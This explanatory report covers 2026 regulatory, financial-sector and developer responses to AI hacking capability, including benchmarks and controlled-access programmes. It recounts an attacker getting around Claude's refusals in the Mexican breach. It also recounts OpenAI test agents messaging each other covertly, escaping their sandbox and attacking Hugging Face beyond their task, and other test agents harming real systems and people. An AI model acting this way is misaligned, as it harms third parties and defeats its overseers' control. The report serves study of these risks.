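# Government and industry responses to frontier AI cyber risk, including guidance for the financial sector

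## How AI hacking ability became a matter for regulators

Frontier AI cyber risk is the danger that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, will help people break into computer systems or will break into them without being asked. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop these models. A model that can write and correct programs can also search them for security flaws. Earlier models mostly helped with single parts of an attack, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find flaws and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Within days, finance ministries and central banks were asking whether banks could withstand attacks that used it. Governments, AI developers and financial supervisors have since tested models before release, limited who may use them, pushed for software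 to be fixed faster, and told banks, insurers and payment systems what they should be able to survive.

### From flaw to repair

A hypothetical mid-sized bank lets mortgage applicants upload scanned payslips. It opens the scans with a program from a free software library that two volunteers maintain and thousands of companies use. Years ago, one of the volunteers made a mistake in the code, and a scan built in a particular way can now make the bank's server release other customers' files. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. As long as neither the volunteers nor the public know of it, it is also a zero-day, named for the number of days defenders have had to prepare.

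A vulnerability does no harm unless somebody works out what the scan must contain and how to get from that one server to the files worth stealing. A working method for doing this is called an exploit, and a skilled person might need three weeks to produce it. Attackers can now give the job to an AI agent, and suppose it needs an afternoon. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run programs, read the error messages and try again without a person directing each step.

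Meanwhile a security researcher finds the same flaw and tells the volunteers privately. They write and publish a patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. The bank remains exposed until its staff learn that the patch exists, find every system that contains the library, check that the new version does not break the mortgage site, and install it, which takes eleven days. Attackers can also read the patch and see from it where the old code went wrong. The remediation window is the time the bank has to fix or shield the flaw before somebody exploits it. Eleven days is fast enough if an attacker needs three weeks to exploit the flaw, but if an attacker needs only an afternoon, the bank must shield the flaw another way, perhaps by switching off uploads, or be ready to notice an intruder, contain the damage and recover.

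The type of model an attacker uses also matters. A developer that rents out access to its model can train it to refuse, watch for misuse and close the attacker's account. The developer can do none of this with an open-weight model, because the attacker downloads its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs it on their own machines.

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, suggests that AI may help attackers more than defenders, even though a bank can use the same models to look for flaws in its own systems. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in, so cheaper tools can favour attack even when both sides adopt them equally fast. The bulletin puts the computing cost of a complete attack at $5,000 to $10,000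 with Anthropic's April model and at as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These figures cover a single attempt and do not allow for failure, which is presumably more common with a $50 attack.

### The Mexican breach

The first case that regulators now cite predates the models that alarmed them. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data, including tax records. The account comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup that published its findings in February and a technical report in April. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI and financial supervision, retells it as a case study. The intruder relied on two ordinary commercial products, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit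 estimates that Claude Code, whose cheapest subscription costs around $20 a month, carried out about 75% of the remote activity.

With Claude's help, one operator could sort through material from hundreds of servers, a job that would normally take a team of analysts, and could prepare attacks in hours instead of the usual days or weeks. The safeguards slowed him down but did not stop him. In session after session, Claude questioned whether he had permission and refused some requests, but he found ways around the refusals.

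The breach is poor evidence that AI can hack on its own. A person directed the campaign throughout and broke into several of the agencies manually. The defences were also weak. Crisanto and colleagues report that patching, replacing old credentials and separating networks could have dealt with many of the flaws. The extent of the damage is disputed. Mexico's tax authority told Bloomberg, in a story ThePrint carried as *Hacker uses Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude to steal Mexican tax & voter data* (2026), that it had found no sign of a breach in its access logs. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access either, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit published its account on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Some accounts describe one attacker, while Live Science describes a small group. The widely repeated figure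 of 195 million people exceeds Mexico's population, so it must be a count of records. There is little doubt that the misuse took place, since Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts involved, though OpenAI maintained that its models had refused to help.

### April 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a free video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched both. It did not put the model on general sale because its safeguards against misuse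 were not ready. Instead, it offered the model to selected companies, including JPMorgan Chase, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic had already been discussing the model with US officials. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury, at short notice, to make sure they understood the risk and were taking precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned, all from banks whose failure could endanger the wider financial system. The administration was then fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's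 presence as a sign that the meeting was unrelated to that dispute. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television that week. He added that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials "have figured everything out", though Anthropic gave a different reason for doing so.

Canada's central bank met the country's main lenders on 10 April. Four days later Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told an audience at Columbia University in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He went on to ask how far the model could find exploitable weaknesses in other people's systems.

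Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the G20 economies, and he asked Anthropic to brief the Board's members on what the model had revealed. The request became public only on 18 May, when Palyekar and Parashuraman relayed a *Financial Times* report for Reuters. Two days later, a Board official said the Board would welcome engagement from AI developers in general (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026, *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement*).

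Nearly all the early evidence of the danger came from Anthropic, the company that had built the model, and some critics accused it of exaggerating the threat to attract attention. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had early access and found that Mythos could take over a simulated company network, but it warned that its simulations had no active defenders. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reported this caveat in the same week as Bailey's speech. By 20 May, Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) described the first fears as "looking overstated". Bailey had also become more measured by the summer. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack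 well-defended targets in the real world, though he did not expect such limits to last.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began a round of internal tests in which each of many thousands of agents had to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden token as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, in sealed-off environments. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never intended to release. It ran with weaker safeguards than customers get because the purpose was to measure what the models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

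Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other, and then to reach the internet. By 11 July they were running their own commands on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using exposed login details and previously unknown flaws. They reached dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after an alarm about its own network, which they had by then also entered. It disclosed this publicly the next day.

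OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days at the company, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reports roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test scored their work, and less to steal the answers. The agents had concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would check how they had obtained the token. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the effort could not have raised their scores. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway.

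After this incident, the sceptics of April can no longer use their best argument, because the agents used zero-days against a real company's live systems without any human telling them to. Testing before release also looks less safe than it did, since the damage happened during a test meant to measure the danger. OpenAI was not the only developer to have such an incident. At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests, according to Tribuna's *Tres versiones de Inteligencia Artificial de Anthropic hackearon tres organizaciones distintas* (2026).

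The OpenAI incident is much weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with a commercial product. The main model was never available outside OpenAI, and the agents had an enormous amount of computing power. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Ordinary management failures also contributed. One internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant. The Mexican case is probably still a better guide to deliberate crime, as is the group that, according to the security firm Straiker, used several commercial models against more than 400 Latin American financial targets (reported in Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado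 con México que usó Claude y Grok*, 2026).

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI limited their investigation to events up to 13 July, which excluded most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. They did not examine how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised Hugging Face, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. They had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

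### Where a response can act

Someone could have prevented or limited the theft in the mortgage bank story at four points, each with different people in charge: the model before its release, access to the model, the flawed library, and the bank itself.

Before an AI model is released, outsiders can examine it only if the developer agrees or is legally required to let them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models in this way, but it is a research body within the science ministry, not a regulator. A government can therefore learn about a model from such tests without necessarily having the power to stop its release.

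Developers also decide who may use their models, though here a government can overrule them. Later in 2026 a US export control directive forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign users from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Crisanto and colleagues, officials were worried that users could get round a safeguard, and they lifted the control after Anthropic added another. Other countries have no comparable power over an American company. British banks were still waiting for Mythos at the end of May, when Bailey told an interviewer that the matter seemed "caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", Reuters reported. American banks of all sizes had also raised concerns about access, according to a Federal Reserve vice chair quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers.

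No one can control access to these abilities once comparable open-weight models appear. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected Chinese open-weight models to have Mythos's abilities within a year and a half, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder*. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models in general trailed the leading closed models by only four to seven months.

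Regulators have the least authority over the flawed software itself. Only a program's maintainers can properly issue its patch, and in the hypothetical case they are two volunteers whom no bank supervisor has licensed. They may also have many reports to review. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, meaning flaws that the model had flagged but someone still had to confirm. Governments have more power over large commercial suppliers. The UK Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, meaning a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once, which brings it under the financial regulators' oversight.

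Banks already have supervisors with the right to ask questions and demand changes. In Britain these are the Bank of England, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has examiners who know the banks' operations well. This largely explains why finance has produced so much guidance so quickly. The supervisors had no power over Anthropic or free-software developers, so they used their power over the firms that might be attacked.

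### What binds and what does not

Official responses to AI hacking take several legal forms, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. A law binds everyone within its scope and courts can enforce it, but it takes a long time to pass. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government hopes will strengthen sectors such as energy and telecoms, had not yet become law when Bailey wrote in July. A supervisor can use powers granted by law to write rules for the firms it oversees. For instance, banks must hold some capital against losses from cyber attacks and other operational failures, and a bank that holds too little has broken a rule even if it is never attacked.

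In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued joint guidance with practical steps for banks, insurers and market infrastructures. The guidance explains how supervisors expect firms to meet existing rules on operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its critical services running through a disruption or to restore them in time. A bank does not break the law by ignoring the guidance, but if it then suffers an outage, its supervisor can ask why it thought the rules required less.

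Anthropic's promise in April to report within 90 days on what it had learned from Project Glasswing was voluntary, so no regulator could have fined the company for staying silent. That month it also kept a model from most of the world, by choice, or by agreement if Hassett's version is right. The export control directive made much the same conduct a legal duty by requiring Anthropic to keep its models from foreign users.

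## How a model's hacking ability is measured

A rule that applies only to dangerous models requires a way to identify them. Evaluators give a model hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The hardest such test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had first offered to selected partners in June, failed every time. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer, in a post quoted in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

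### Capture-the-flag challenges

The simplest kind of test, the capture-the-flag challenge, comes from contests between human hackers. The evaluator plants a flaw in a small system and hides a piece of text, the flag, behind it. The model has to find the flaw, work out how to use it and submit the flag. Marking is easy because the flag is either right or wrong.

AISI uses 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty. The easiest suit a person with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest require at least ten years of experience. In AISI's spring tests, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap between the top two is probably too small to rank them.

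These challenges test one skill at a time. A model may be able to crack a cipher and take over a website, but fail at an attack that needs thirty such steps in the right order. The challenges are also becoming too easy. By the spring, the best models solved so many of AISI's tasks that it had to limit how much computing power they could use to tell them apart.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack route of 32 steps. The model has to steal passwords from browsers and password stores, move from one part of the network to the next, and copy data from a protected database. A human expert would need about 14 to 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, has only seven steps, but each takes more work. The model starts in the ordinary office network of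 a simulated power plant and has to reach the industrial controls and disrupt the cooling system. This would take an expert about 15 hours, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
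| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared Mythos Preview's three successes with GPT-5.5's two, but ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which doubled the number of successes and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower. A regulator relying on a test of the April version would have missed this improvement, because the model's name had not changed.

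AISI planted a weak route for the model to find in both of these older ranges, but not in Zero Energy. It built Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Staff computers, management systems and research systems each have their own login system, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and the computers run protective software. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to obtain the scrambled form of the password that controls the research systems.

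The two Astra models made guesses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those guesses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats. Nobody was monitoring the network, so no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in password protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patches issued since the start of September. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which AISI called unusual for a company today.

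The most awkward caveat is that AISI had misconfigured a router. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach the protected systems without first breaking into the machines on its edge, a step AISI had meant to require. The error weakens the result but does not make it worthless, because real networks contain similar mistakes and attackers look for them.

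### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

In some benchmarks, the model is told that a flaw exists and only has to produce a working exploit, which is the ability that matters most once a patch is public. ExploitGym, the largest discussed here, has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The model passes a task if it achieves something concrete, such as running unauthorised code. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% in the autumn, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Earlier in the year, Mythos Preview had led with 157 successes (17%), followed by GPT-5.5 with 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 with 54 (6%). Claude Opus 4.6 had only 15, although it could already find zero-days in complex software. Finding flaws and exploiting them are evidently separate abilities, and the ability to exploit them grew faster in 2026.

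GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on a similar benchmark, ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that the result was inflated, because a model may have read about old flaws during training. So it collected 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On these, the model scored 39.0%. It may have memorised answers to the old test, or the new flaws may be harder, and we cannot tell which from the two scores. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that the model found and used two zero-days, which it cannot have memorised, while taking the new test.

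Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has a benchmark called FrontierCyber that measures how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the benchmark's easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, on medium ones from 15% to 30%, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier, "Elite". Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that human judgments of difficulty are a poor guide to how well a model will do.

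### What the scores depend on

A model's score depends partly on the test set-up, including the computing budget. Evaluators measure this budget in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its older ranges, and it found that the newest models would probably get further with more. A low score may therefore reflect the token budget more than the model's ability.

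A model's hacking ability also depends on the software around it, which passes its commands to other programs, returns the results and keeps notes. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of surrounding software then closed the gap. This is a problem for any rule that lists dangerous models by name, because someone can make an unlisted model more dangerous without changing the model itself.

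AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is a sensible way to learn the most a model could do for someone who stole it or got around its restrictions, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer can do with the model on sale.

A regulator also can't learn from these scores whether a model will attack something nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI built a test for this after the Hugging Face break-in, which had begun during a run of ExploitGym. The test gave models the hardest tasks from that benchmark and left nearby security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, targeted the bait in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

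AISI's own testing has also gone wrong. In August it disclosed that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It paused its most dangerous tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume. AISI is one of the main public sources of evidence about dangerous models, and it could not run its most important tests for several weeks.

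### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that an attack with Mythos Preview costs $5,000 to $10,000, assuming that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens at cloud prices. Using the same method, they estimate that an attack with other frontier models, such as GPT-5.5, costs about a fifth as much.

AISI's recorded costs are far lower. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI paper, puts a range run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's costs are probably lower because an agent rereads the record of its own work at every step, and developers charge much less for text that a model has already processed.

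An attacker cares about the cost per success, which is the cost of one run divided by the chance that it works. DeepSeek's $1.19 is therefore less alarming than it looks, because on The Last Ones the model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also failed to finish the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and every run succeeded, so each success cost about that much. The models had no safeguards to get round and no defenders to avoid, both of which would add to a criminal's costs. Even so, computing costs are unlikely to deter anyone who could profit from robbing a bank.

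### How fast the ability is growing

AISI tracks progress over time by estimating how long a human expert would need for each of its capture-the-flag tasks, then finding the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI caps every attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, but the cap understates what the new ones can do.

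In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that leaving out any one model moves the estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At the February rate, task length grows over a given number of months by a factor of

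growth = 2^(months / 4.7)

A government review of 30 days is just under one month. Two to the power of 0.21 is about 1.16, so the leading models' task length would grow by about 16% while the review went on. Over a year it would grow almost sixfold. The results change a good deal with the assumed doubling time:

| Doubling time | 30 days | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 9% growth | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
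| 4.7 months | 16% growth | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 4.1 months | 18% growth | 2.0 times | 3.3 times | 7.6 times |

The true rate since February is probably faster than 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks were too short to measure either model properly. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

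A smooth curve also hides that progress reaches the public in jumps, when companies release new models. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from complete failure to complete success from one generation to the next. For a government reviewing a model for 30 days, whether that model makes such a jump matters more than the average growth over that period.

A longer task horizon makes serious attacks more feasible, but it is not a forecast of losses, and doubling it does not double the danger. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need, and models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly while quickly finishing others that take people days. An 80% success rate is also an odd standard for judging criminal use, because a criminal can try again. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, if the attempts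 are independent. On a well-monitored network, however, the first failure may alert the defenders, and AISI's tasks don't include defenders. The attacker must also choose a worthwhile target and find a way to profit from the break-in.

### How far open-weight models trail

The lag before open-weight models catch up is the time defenders have to prepare. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from February on capture-the-flag tasks, but on the ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has fewer ranges than tasks. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so AISI repeated the request.

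At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones. If a closed model could reliably do tasks that take an expert eight hours, an open model would manage tasks of roughly three to four and a half hours.

A newer comparison suggests that the lag has changed little, while downloadable models have become much more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released it in October and made its parameters public in November. On three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones, Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June to selected defenders only. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. On this measure, the restriction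 on Mythos 5 therefore gave defenders about five months, well within Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast of a year and a half.

### From scores to thresholds

The large developers have written safety frameworks that tie precautions to levels of ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber risk, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

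On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. Before confirming the rating, it paused internal work with the model wherever security fell short of new, stricter requirements, among other steps described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It also delayed parts of the model's development and release. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first at this level.

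No benchmark score triggered that decision automatically. The framework does not define how many systems count as "many", or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI combined its benchmark results with work by experts, who had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as somebody opened a file. This test is closer than any benchmark percentage to the danger the threshold describes, but outsiders cannot easily repeat it, and OpenAI judged the evidence itself while wanting to sell the model. AISI has since provided some independent support, concluding that its Zero Energy results were consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models.

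Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also describes a level of harm in words. In its 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company sets an alert threshold below that level so that a strong test result leads to closer study before a model reaches the level itself.

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy named cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. Benchmarks could not have provided a threshold when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the model had reached the top of nearly all of them, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's safety documentation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.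 OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general release on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell.

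## How developers limit access to models that can hack

Under controlled access, a developer offers a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to selected or verified users. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to organisations it had selected, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards to everyone and relaxed those safeguards for people who proved who they were and what work they did. By October the two companies had much the same arrangement, with each selling a version with safeguards to the public and less restricted versions to customers it had checked.

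### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members for the software they maintain. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a small group of members can protect many people. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations, bringing the initial group to roughly 50.

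On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. According to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), organisations are eligible if a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet the company's security requirements before it got the model. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

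Members used the model to search their own code, write patches and simulate attacks on their own systems. At first, they reportedly could not share what they found. The site Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic amended its confidentiality agreement in May so that members could share vulnerability data with open-source maintainers, outside security teams and the public. If the original terms were that strict, a member that found a flaw in someone else's library could not have told the people who could fix it.

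### One model, two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members with the cyber safeguards lifted. Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, averaged over all customers. Most customers presumably never ask about security, so a professional tester would trigger the classifiers far more often.

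Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. It promised to use the records only for safety and to log every time an employee looks at them. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks show up only across many requests, each harmless by itself. The retention is a real drawback for a bank that wants to scan confidential code.

In August the company added a more indirect form of access. Customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, could have Mythos 5 search code they owned, but they received only a list of findings and suggested patches, and a person had to approve each patch. Customers could not talk to the model, so they could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Anthropic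 was also working with security vendors to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

### Anthropic's current terms

Since 6 October, organisations have been able to apply for access to Anthropic's Mythos models through a three-tier programme, which now includes the newest model, Mythos 5.2. *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page for applicants, sets out the terms. Glasswing's members moved into the top tier without a new review.

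The hypothetical mortgage bank would start with Defense Access, which covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. One administrator applies for the whole organisation, gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The bank must confirm that staff log in with more than a password. It must also replace its API keys, the secret codes that let its programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, staff need a login method that a fake website cannot capture, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed. The two volunteers who maintain the flawed library could also apply as individuals on a paid plan. They would need a passport or similar document and perhaps a live selfie.

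A bank that wants to attack its own systems to find weaknesses needs Red Team Access, which allows exploit development and authorised break-in tests. Anthropic asks for evidence of a working security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The bank names the team and its leader, and confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It must also show the team's competence through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report, and it needs background checks and company-controlled devices. No more than 75 people may use the access. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

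Specialized Access lets up to 25 people test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant. An applicant must show that it is allowed to test such systems and list what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Most banks would not qualify, because running critical infrastructure is not enough.

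Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves. Everyone in the programme must accept data retention, except some customers with an existing exemption, and by default people at Anthropic can review what its automated monitoring flags. The company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation that uses the model through Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit on users in the upper two tiers, all its workspaces automatically lose access until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

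### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI began checking users before Mythos appeared. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme for doing so on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a general programming model. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer requests, and planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

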